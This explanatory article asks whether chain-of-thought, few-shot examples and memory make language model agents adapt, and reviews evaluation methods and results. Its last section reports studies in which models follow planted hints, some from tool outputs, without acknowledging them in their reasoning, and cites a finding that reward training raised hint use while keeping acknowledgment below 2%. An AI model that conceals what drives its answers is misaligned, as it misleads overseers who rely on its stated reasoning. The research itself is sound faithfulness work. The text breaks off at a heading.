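# Whether chain-of-thought and other prompting methods make language model agents adapt

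## What prompts, scaffolds and weights are, and what counts as adaptation

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with several steps, such as repairing software or filling in forms. Developers can change how an agent behaves without retraining its model. They can reword its instructions, ask for written reasoning before each answer (chain-of-thought prompting), or store notes from earlier tasks and supply them in later ones. All of these can raise an agent's success rate. Researchers disagree about whether the agent has then adjusted to its circumstances or the new text has only helped the model use abilities it already had from training.

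### How a fixed model can behave differently

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Each computation depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights, written θ, are the numbers inside the model that are set during training. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes them as the strengths of connections between artificial neurons, which start out random and are adjusted during training. Ordinary use of a released model, such as typing praise into a chat, does not change them. The context, written c, is all the text the model can read at that moment, including instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools.

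Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c). Here π stands for a set of probabilities, the dot for any possible output, and the bar for "given". If the model's design is fixed, experience can then influence later behaviour in two ways, by changing c or by changing θ. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, start from the same expression and also treat c and θ as the parts that can be adapted.

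Because π is a set of probabilities, an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time even if c and θ haven't changed. If an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts, two independent attempts will have different outcomes 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A single improved run is therefore weak evidence, and comparing success rates over many runs is more useful.

A prompt is text that someone puts into the context to steer the model. A few-shot example is an input in the prompt paired with the desired output. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) defines in-context learning as a model with frozen weights performing a new task after reading a few such examples. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the term to any adaptation to a given context. Under this wider definition, adapting to feedback or to records of past attempts also counts.

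A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer or action. These steps become part of the context, so if z is the written reasoning, the model produces its answer from π_θ(· | c, z) instead of π_θ(· | c). Writing z can let the model store intermediate results. But because the model generates z from π_θ(· | c), z adds no fact about the world that was missing from both the weights and the original context.

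In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and an update to the weights makes the better-scoring kinds of output more likely. Developers usually use it to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought without being asked. A reasoning model's tendency to work step by step is stored in the weights θ, while an ordinary model needs a prompt to supply it through c.

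An agent runs a language model in a loop in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and acts again. The program around the model is the scaffold, which some papers call a harness. It builds the context, runs the tools and determines when to call the model again. It may also manage an external memory, which is text it stores outside the model and later puts back into the context. For example, one memory entry in Wang and colleagues' work reads "the user prefers simple wording".

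The loop gives an agent new information, such as an error message, which written reasoning alone cannot provide, however long it is. In *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) class chain of thought as static planning. They contrast it with dynamic planning, as in ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions and takes in feedback from the environment.

### An expense claim with a hidden rule

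Different kinds of improvement can look alike. In an invented example, an office agent must file expense claims in a web system with a box marked only "Date". The system reads dates as day first, but nothing on the page indicates this, and the agent usually writes the month first. When it enters 25 March as 03/25/2026, the system returns "invalid entry" because there is no 25th month. It then enters a claim for 4 March as 03/04/2026, which the system accepts and files under 3 April.

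In a 365-day year, a month-first agent would get 12 dates right, those where the day and month are the same number. It would have its entries rejected on 221 dates and silently misfile the other 132. The agent could improve at four levels: elicitation, within-task adaptation, cross-task adaptation and persistent learning. These differ in where the useful information comes from and how long its effect lasts. In-context learning is a mechanism that can operate at several of these levels.

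### Elicitation

Elicitation brings out an ability that the weights already hold, without giving the model new information about the task. Suppose the developer adds one sentence to the prompt: "Consider the format of every field before you fill it in." The agent now writes a few lines of reasoning, noting that the company's address is in Dublin and that people in Ireland write the day first, and enters 25/03/2026. The added sentence didn't mention dates. The address was already in the context, and the fact about Irish dates came from the weights.

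The evidence for elicitation is a better first attempt, made before the expense system has responded to anything and under a prompt that contains no information about the task. Elicitation is easy to confuse with instruction, in which the agent uses a fact that the developer discovered and wrote into the prompt, such as "dates go day first". It is also easy to confuse with adaptation to the system, but the reasoning about Dublin would have produced the same day-first date even if the software had been American and had required the month first.

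Few-shot examples are harder to classify. Three old expense claims with dates like 25/03/2026 might teach the agent the system's date rule, or they might only cue a convention already in the weights. De Wynter (2025) writes in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that "knowing is not always the same as learning". To separate the two, de Wynter set tasks in artificial alphabets, so that the model had to infer the pattern from the examples. A similar test for expenses would use a date format that no country uses, such as one with the year in the middle. An agent that filed claims correctly from these examples could not be relying on a remembered national format.

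### Within-task adaptation

Within-task adaptation occurs when an agent revises its strategy because of what it learns while working. After the message "invalid entry", the agent opens a colleague's approved claim, finds the date 28/02/2026 and infers that the day comes first. It refiles the claim for 25 March, then corrects the claim for 4 March, which the system had already accepted.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines adaptation in this sense as "task-consistent recovery", meaning that the agent revises the strategy that no longer works and still completes the original task, by any method. In one example, an agent saves its output to a directory it assumes is writable. The changed environment makes that directory read-only, while the instruction and the test of success stay the same.

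Good evidence of adaptation comes from a pair of tasks that share a goal but differ in one condition that the agent's usual strategy relied on. The adaptation gap is the drop in success rate between the two tasks. A record of the agent's steps should also show that it encountered evidence of the change before it changed its approach. Singh and colleagues add a variant in which the instruction states the change but gives no advice on handling it. This helps separate agents that cannot find the problem from agents that cannot solve it.

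Blind retrying can look like this kind of adaptation. An agent that tries one date format after another until the system accepts one will eventually file the claim for 25 March correctly. But it will still misfile the claim for 4 March, because the system accepts the first format the agent tries. A strategy that never depended on the changed condition can also be mistaken for adaptation. An agent that picks dates from a pop-up calendar will succeed under either convention, so its success doesn't show that it can revise anything.

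### Cross-task adaptation

Later in the same session, the agent receives a second claim, for a train ticket bought on 6 May. The record of the earlier trouble is still in the context, and the agent writes 06/05/2026 on the first try. This is cross-task adaptation, in which the agent does better on a later task because of experience kept from an earlier one. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling changes during a task "intra-test-time evolution" and what carries over to future tasks "inter-test-time evolution".

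Only the agent's first attempt at a new task counts as a test of adaptation. Mirtaheri and colleagues score the agent on each task before any experience from that task enters its context or updates its weights. As a stateless baseline, they run the same agent on the same tasks in the same order with nothing carried over. The gain is the agent's average success rate over all the tasks minus the baseline's. Wang and colleagues follow a similar rule with human users. They judge the first draft that the agent produces alone, guided only by earlier sessions.

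Without the baseline, a run of easy claims at the end of the day would look like progress, and so would a second attempt at a claim the agent had already seen rejected. A claim for 5 May is useless as a test case because 05/05/2026 is right under both date conventions. A long record of past work might also make the agent more careful, whatever the record contains. Giving the agent an equally long record from an unrelated system would show how much of the improvement depends on the lesson about dates.

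### Persistent learning

The agent loses its context when the session closes. To file expenses correctly next month, it needs something that outlasts the session, such as a note in external memory ("expense system: day before month") or a change to its weights. Both count as persistent learning. An agent can adapt well within a task without any persistent learning, but it then has to rediscover the date rule in each new session.

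To test for adaptation, an evaluator opens a fresh session, preferably after a delay, and scores the agent's first attempt. The evaluator then removes the suspected source of the improvement and tests again. If the errors return after a saved note is deleted, the note was producing the improvement. If the change is in a small add-on set of weights, the evaluator can unload the add-on and make the same comparison.

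Some cases that look like adaptation are not. The "later" test may have taken place inside one long session, with the old record still in the model's context. The vendor may have replaced the model in the meantime. Or a person may have done the learning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, point to the rule files that developers write for coding assistants and revise as a project changes. The assistant improves over the months, but its own experience does not drive the revisions.

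A change to the weights does not necessarily last either, and it can be lost sooner than a plain text note. Test-time training updates weights while a model is in use. Mirtaheri and colleagues observe that such methods mainly train for one input, one task or a fixed set of them, and then reset.

### Two usages of "learning"

Some writers would not call the agent with the note a learner. An article in Transformer defines learning narrowly, as "the thing that happens when a model updates its weights". It compares a chatbot with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The practical worry behind the comparison is that a note helps only if the scaffold retrieves it and the model then acts on it, and that each note takes up room in a limited context.

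The broad usage counts any mechanism that raises competence through experience as adaptation, and it predates chatbots. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces the idea of "fixed-weight learning" to work by Cotter, Conwell and Younger in the early 1990s. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes learning in two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks, which produces a model that can itself learn. In the inner loop, the trained model adjusts its internal representations to the examples in its context while the weights stay fixed.

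Learning theory gives the broad usage some formal support. De Wynter uses the "probably approximately correct" framework, in which a learner has learned a task if, with high probability, its error on new cases stays below a set bound. De Wynter also requires the bound to hold when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. The framework does not restrict how the learner does this, so in-context learning can qualify. Models may not meet the definition in practice, however. In de Wynter's experiments on four models from 2023 and 2024, accuracy was brittle as the test cases moved away from the examples.

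Other papers draw the boundary differently. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) accepts changes to context and tools as well as to weights, provided that they stem from experience and have a lasting effect on how the agent acts. Hou and colleagues hold that hand-made improvements to a harness do part of the job of continual learning but are a different mechanism, because a person completes the feedback loop. Jiang and colleagues use the related term "adaptation" most broadly. They count prompt engineering as a lightweight form of it, which would include the developer typing in the date rule.

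Part of this disagreement is about what "learned" means, which further experiments would not settle. Everyone involved could watch the agent file next month's claims correctly, confirm that its weights had not changed, delete the note and see the errors return, and still disagree about whether the agent had learned.

But people who deny that an agent "genuinely" adapts are often also predicting how it will behave. They may expect it to go wrong on a leave-request form from the same vendor that also reads dates day first, to keep following the note after the IT department has switched the system to another format, or to lose the note among thousands of others. Each prediction can be tested by measuring success rates under stated conditions, as can the dispute over whether deployed models need weight updates. People can expect the agent to pass or fail all of these tests whether they use "learning"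 narrowly or broadly.

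## Measuring what chain-of-thought adds to an answer

A chain of thought changes a model's context but not its weights, so an evaluator can measure its effect by running the same model on the same questions with and without one. Researchers who did this in 2022 reported gains of up to 61 percentage points on school arithmetic. Gains that large leave little doubt that something improved, but they don't show whether the improvement came from the reasoning, the extra tokens, the examples in the prompt or the way the evaluator read the answers.

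### How to run the comparison

The evaluator runs the same model version on the same questions with two prompts, one that asks for the answer alone and one that asks for reasoning first. The evaluator also uses the same rule to extract the final answer in both cases. The results can then be compared question by question, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference than comparing two averages.

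In an invented test of n = 500 questions, a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt both lead to the right answer on 240 questions and both lead to a wrong one on 130. Only the chain-of-thought prompt leads to the right answer on b = 90 questions, and only the direct prompt does on c = 40. The direct score is therefore 56% and the chain-of-thought score 66%, a benefit of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the benefit is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, or 2.2 points, so the true benefit probably lies between 6 and 14 points.

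That interval reflects chance in which questions were chosen. It gives little information about how the result would change with different wording, a different order of examples or a new random sample of the model's outputs. To measure that, the evaluator has to repeat the whole test under each variation and report the spread.

Chain-of-thought also uses more tokens. If a direct answer takes 10 tokens and a chain takes 150, the chains in the invented test use 70,000 extra tokens to gain 50 correct answers, or 1,400 tokens for each. A fair comparison allows the direct condition the same number of tokens. The evaluator can put meaningless tokens before the direct answer to test whether length alone helps, or draw 15 direct answers and take the most common one to test whether reasoning is a better use of 150 tokens than repeated sampling.

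### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the few-shot version of the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For most of their arithmetic tests, they wrote eight questions with worked solutions and put them before each test question. The comparison prompt contained questions and final answers but no working. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the worked solutions raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B (a model with 540 billion weights) from 17.9% to 56.9%. The score of a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%.

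Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models. The score of the 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues noticed that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains. The method also had little room to improve scores on easy questions, since PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on one-operation problems both with and without it. On CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, it lowered GPT-3's score from 79.5% to 73.5%.

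Wei and colleagues tested several variants of chain-of-thought prompting on the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA to find out which part of the method mattered. They ran each variant with the examples in five orders. The table gives the average GSM8K score and the standard deviation across those orders.

| What the model writes | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% ± 0.4 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% ± 0.2 |
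| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% ± 0.3 |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% ± 0.4 |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% ± 0.4 |

The gain of 7.8 points is far larger than the spread from reordering the examples. The row of dots, which gave the model extra tokens with no content, did not help. But the row had only one dot for each character in the equation needed for the problem. A full written solution is usually longer, so this control did not fully match its token budget. A model that has not practiced using dots for calculation might also gain nothing from more of them.

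The answer-first variant tests another explanation, that worked solutions help only by reminding the model of relevant mathematics. The prompt still contained the worked solutions, but the score stayed at the baseline, so the reasoning seems to help only when it comes before the answer. Later experiments test this more directly by altering the model's own chain of thought.

### A single added sentence

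Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. Then they fed the question and reasoning back with a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The score of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

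For comparison, eight examples without reasoning brought the MultiArith score to 33.8%, and eight examples with reasoning brought it to 93.0%. A sentence with no arithmetic in it therefore raised the score more than eight examples without reasoning did.

The wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen phrases on MultiArith. The nine that encouraged reasoning scored from 45.7% ("The answer is after the proof.") to 78.7% (the standard sentence). "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so repeating the run would show no variation. The spread across the nine phrases is a better guide to how much the result depends on the prompt. Anyone who picks the best of several phrases should also score it on fresh questions, since part of its lead may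 be luck.

Their results also show that the measured gain can depend on how answers are extracted. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should succeed about half the time. With one extraction phrase, the model scored 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the plainer phrase "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. The 12.7% probably came from outputs that the extraction rule could not read as yes or no. Kojima and colleagues accordingly reported no gain on commonsense questions. The extraction phrase made little difference on MultiArith, where the model scored 22.7% without reasoning and 79.3% with it under the plainer phrase.

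### Voting over several chains

With greedy decoding, the model generates a single chain of thought, and one mistake in it can make the answer wrong. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead randomly sampled 40 chains for each question and kept the most common final answer. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised PaLM 540B's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%, averaged over ten runs with a standard deviation of at most half a point. It takes up to 40 times as much compute, although Wang and colleagues say that 5 or 10 chains give most of the benefit.

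The chains of thought in a vote all come from the same weights and context, and none contains an observation that the others lack. Voting therefore makes the model return its most common answer more often, but does not check whether that answer is correct.

A small calculation shows this. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p on each independent attempt. With five attempts, the vote is right when at least three of them are:

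P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right about 68% of the time. For p = 0.4, it is right about 32% of the time. With 41 attempts, these figures become roughly 90% and 10%. Adding votes therefore raises accuracy on questions where p is above 0.5 and lowers it where p is below 0.5.

A benchmark average mixes the two kinds of question. If the model has a 60% chance on three-quarters of the questions and a 40% chance on the other quarter, five votes raise the average from 55% to 59%, while the score on that quarter falls by 8 points. With equal numbers of each kind, the average stays at 50%.

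When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong numbers, 40 attempts will produce about 12 votes for the right answer and 4 for each wrong one. This is why voting suits arithmetic problems with open-ended numerical answers.

In some of Wang and colleagues' results, voting had nothing to amplify. In one test, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion weights, scored 50.4% with a single chain and 50.5% with voting. On a test of joining the last letters of four words, it scored zero both ways. LaMDA improved only from 72.4% to 73.5% on the coin test. If each chain had had a 72% chance of being right on every coin question, a vote of 40 chains would almost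 always have been right. LaMDA's errors must therefore have been concentrated on particular questions, where most of its chains agreed on the wrong answer.

Voting can also make it harder to compare reasoning with direct answers. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM 540B scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with a single chain and 88.4% with a vote over chains. Wang and colleagues say that voting made up for the harm a chain had done. But the vote used many attempts per question, compared with one for direct answers. Without a vote over direct answers, the result does not show that reasoning contributed anything on this test.

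### Why written steps help

One explanation is that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, carry out longer calculations. To produce each token, the model passes information through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how long a calculation can be when every step needs the result of the previous one. A written token becomes part of the input to the next pass, which can continue the calculation from there. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) credits this account to Feng and colleagues, who published it in 2023.

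Tracking objects through a series of swaps is a clear case. Five cups in a row hide the letters A to E. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, and finally 1 and 4. Where is A? A model that writes out the row after each swap would produce the following.

| Swap | Row after the swap |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
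| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D B E A |
| 3 and 5 | C D A E B |
| 1 and 4 | E D A C B |

A is in position 3. To write each line, the model only has to copy the line above and exchange two letters. The work per line stays the same whether there are 6 swaps or 600. A model that answers directly has to work through all the swaps in the layers available before its first token.

Theorists have made this precise by asking which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits that have a fixed number of layers, gates that can take majority votes, and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve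 Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tightens this to AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates, for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. It then proves that T written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

How much power a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input length n. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain whose length grows like the logarithm of n adds little. A chain that grows in proportion to n adds more power on sequential problems, and a chain of polynomial length lets a transformer solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on length, a transformer can imitate any computer program. In the proofs, much as in the cups example, the written tokens record the machine's state and each pass of the model carries out one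 step.

The example uses five cups because with four or fewer, mathematicians know shortcuts that let fixed-depth circuits find the final arrangement. They know of none for five and conjecture that none exists. The serial-problems paper tested small transformers on combining such rearrangements and found that a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers. Kojima and colleagues had found a smaller effect with three shuffled objects, where "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's accuracy from 31.3%, about the level of guessing, to 52.4%.

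These theorems are limited evidence about real models because they show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. They also concern inputs that grow without bound, while any real question has a fixed length. Swaps can be combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so 1,024 swaps need only ten rounds. A deep model that had learned to do this could in principle track quite long sequences without written steps. So the theorems explain how a chain can help with long sequential problems, but they don't prove that a model needs one for any particular question.

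### Familiar steps and accumulated errors

Written steps may also help by turning an unfamiliar question into familiar ones. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 7 × 26. A model trained only on single-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10 and addition can still find the answer through steps that resemble its training data: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, and 140 + 42 = 182.

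The same analysis explains how a chain can do harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most the sum of two parts, if the measure of error is suitably well behaved and a chain of correct steps would lead to the right answer. The first part is the error the model would make on the last step if all earlier steps were correct. It can be small even for a hard question, because the last step may be easy. The second part is the error that reasoning in stages adds when the model follows its own earlier mistakes to a different last step. It can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps or grow exponentially.

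Three invented calculations illustrate the patterns. If each step halves the error from earlier steps and adds one unit of its own, the total never exceeds two units. If each step leaves the earlier error unchanged and adds one unit, the total can reach 100 units after 100 steps. If the task is to square a number ten times, mistakenly starting with 1.01 instead of 1 gives a final answer of about 26,600 instead of 1.

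Even a low error rate per step makes mistakes likely in a long chain. If the model writes each row of the cups correctly 99% of the time, it gets through 6 swaps without a mistake 94% of the time, 50 swaps 61% of the time, and 200 swaps 13% of the time. The chain makes long problems possible, but each added step is another chance for error. This is one reason to report results by problem length as well as on average.

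Some researchers put more weight on recall. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes the mechanism as not fully understood and cites a proposal by Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh that chains help partly by bringing relevant information into the context. The proposal fits the expense agent in Dublin, which recalled how people in Ireland write dates. It fits the arithmetic results less well, since Wei and colleagues' answer-first variant kept the worked solutions in the prompt and gained nothing. Recall and serial computation can both contribute, in proportions that vary by task.

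### Whether the prompt elicits ability or supplies it

Kojima and colleagues' prompt, "Let's think step by step," is an almost perfect example of elicitation because it is the same for problems about arithmetic, coin flips and shuffled objects, and contains no facts about any of them.

The effect of worked examples is less clear, because they might teach the model a method. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing all the numbers in the worked solutions except the final answers with random ones. One example contained the line "7 + 6 = 5". LaMDA scored 14.9% on GSM8K with these faulty examples and 17.1% with correct ones. Wei and colleagues had measured 6.5% for the same model with no reasoning in the examples. If the model were learning arithmetic from the examples, the false sums should have lowered its score more.

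The 2.2-point drop is also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues reported 14.3% for LaMDA with correct examples, while Wang and colleagues reported 17.1% for what they describe as the same prompts. That 2.8-point difference is larger than the drop from the faulty numbers. The test also left much of each solution sound, because the wording still showed which quantities to combine and in what order. It suggests that correct numbers matter little in the examples, but it doesn't show that a nonsensical method would work equally well.

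Other results suggest that the text of a prompt can supply something the model would not produce unaided. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write a worked example that succeeded, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. On the coin test, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's worked examples and 71.4% with another's. The better prompts probably contained a usable procedure, which makes them closer to instruction. This may also be why eight worked examples scored higher than the single sentence on MultiArith, 93.0% against 78.7%.

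The serial-computation results raise a different problem with the word "elicitation". If a model can track fifty swaps in writing but not in one pass, the prompt has done more than reveal an answer the model could already have given directly. The ability depends on both the weights and the written steps, though the steps add no outside facts.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the general-purpose sentence elicits skills the model already has. Worked examples seem to both elicit skills and instruct the model, in proportions that depend on the task. The failures of small models also suggest elicitation, since the eight worked examples that raised PaLM 540B's score by 39 points did not help a model that lacked the underlying skills.

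### Where the benefit appears

Early researchers chose tasks on which they expected reasoning to help, so their headline results are weak evidence about tasks in general. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a 2024 meta-analysis, gathered results from more than 100 papers and ran new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. It found strong benefits mainly on mathematics and logic, and much smaller benefits on other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with chain-of-thought, except where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

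This matches the earlier pattern, in which chains helped most on problems with many dependent steps and least on those that needed one step or a remembered fact. Writing out the steps may help an agent a lot when it plans a route through dependent steps, but hardly at all when it has to know which button a website uses. A score on maths problems therefore can't replace a test on the agent's own tasks.

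The models in the 2022 experiments also needed a prompt to make them reason, but reasoning models don't. If the evaluator tests a reasoning model with and without "think step by step" in the prompt, both conditions contain a chain of thought, so a difference near zero shows only that the instruction is redundant, not that reasoning is useless. To measure the effect of the reasoning itself, the evaluator has to turn it off, where the developer allows this, or limit its length and plot the score against the number of tokens used.

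There is also less room for improvement. If a reasoning model already scores 90% without being asked to reason, a prompt can add at most 10 points, and any extra tokens it causes still cost money and take time. The large gains of 2022 came from models that had the relevant skills but did not use them by default, so those gains poorly predict what the same prompt will do for a model already trained to reason step by step.

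### What reinforcement learning adds

The question of elicitation also arises in training, where researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning ability or only makes it more likely to produce good chains it could already produce. The second possibility, known as sharpening, resembles voting, except that it changes the model's weights. Wang and colleagues proposed training a model on answers chosen by voting so that it could give the better answer in a single attempt.

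Researchers often investigate this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises p to 60%, the trained model is thirty times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the original model could already reach a solution.

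In a hypothetical case of sharpening, the original model might have a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it could have a 90% chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 65% | 70% |
| 50 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the original overtakes it after about a dozen. A reasonable conclusion is that training concentrated the model on certain solutions and lost others. If the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts both received, that would be evidence of new ability.

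There are several reasons to doubt such a test. Allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses, and 50 random guesses at a question with five options will almost certainly include the right one. The evaluator therefore needs problems whose answers are hard to guess, or must check the reasoning as well as the result. A crossing of this kind also describes one training run, and longer training, or training on problems that the original model never solves, might give a different result. Finally, zero successes do not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model that fails 1,000 times in a row could still have a chance of success as high as about 0.3% per attempt.

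Reinforcement learning can also give the model information that was in neither its weights nor its context, through the scores its answers receive, while voting adds no new information. Training can therefore, in principle, correct the model on a problem where most of its chains agree on a wrong answer, whereas voting would only reinforce that answer. Whether a given training run has done so has to be tested.

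Part of the dispute is about how rare a success can be before it stops counting as an ability. The original model can technically produce a solution that appears once in a million attempts, but nobody could find it in practice without a way to check a million answers. An agent that is about to send a payment or delete a file usually gets one attempt, so a rise in its success rate from 2% to 60% matters a great deal to its user, however the rise is described. Either way, the change happened in training, before the agent began the user's task, so it would not show that the agent adapts to what it encounters during the task.

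## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

If a model's average score rises when it writes a chain of thought, the writing has changed some of its answers. On any particular question, though, the model may have been able to choose its answer before writing any steps, and then written steps to fit it. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. It covers dependence (whether a different chain would have led to a different answer) and disclosure (whether the chain mentions what influenced the answer). A chain can have one without the other. For example, the expense agent's line about Dublin might determine the date the agent enters but omit a colleague's old claim that also influenced the choice.

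A correct answer is weak evidence that the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it produced the answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found that unfaithful reasoning was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was correct. Evaluators therefore change the question or the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

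### Planting a hint

The evaluator asks the model a question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the evaluator checks whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, biasing models towards certain answers, for example with few-shot examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the models' answers followed these cues although their chains of thought never mentioned them.

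Suppose a hint changes 40 of 100 answers to the hinted one, and the chain mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases. The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint didn't change their answers and the chain had no influence to disclose. With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 14% and 40%.

Some of the 40 answers might have changed without the hint. If 6 answers move to the same option when the evaluator repeats the questions without it, the hint probably caused only about 34 changes, and the rate could be as high as 29%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by hinting only at wrong answers, on questions the model first answered correctly. It also uses open-ended questions, so the model will rarely give the hinted answer by chance.

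In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By Young's account, when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to earn reward, the rate of acknowledgment stayed below 2%.

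Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, and was 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key but only 35.5% for a false claim about the model's own earlier answer.

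DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its earlier 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain the difference. The method of judging alone can change the rate substantially. One judge, a language model asked whether the chain depended on the hint, counted 53.9% of chains as acknowledging the professor. A second method, which also accepted any chain containing a phrase like "the professor believes", counted 97.3%. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same hints and the same judge.

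Emails, notes and other material returned by tools can also influence an agent. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They used cues that revealed which side of an issue the user favoured, and put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output. They counted a chain of thought as disclosing the influence only if it included a stated decision to tailor the answer.

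Every model disclosed less when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also disclosed less when it had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tools by at most 7 points.

Gema and colleagues also report the share of all cued answers that follow the cue without disclosing it. In the invented count, this share is 30 of 100. A model that changed only 4 of 100 answers and disclosed the cue in 1 of them would have the same 25% disclosure rate but only 3 undisclosed changes.

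If the hint determines the answer and the model then writes its reasoning to justify that answer, the model would rarely mention the hint. But a hint can also change which considerations the model writes down, and those considerations can then lead it to the answer. The hint test cannot distinguish these cases because the evaluator never alters the written reasoning.

### Cutting the chain short

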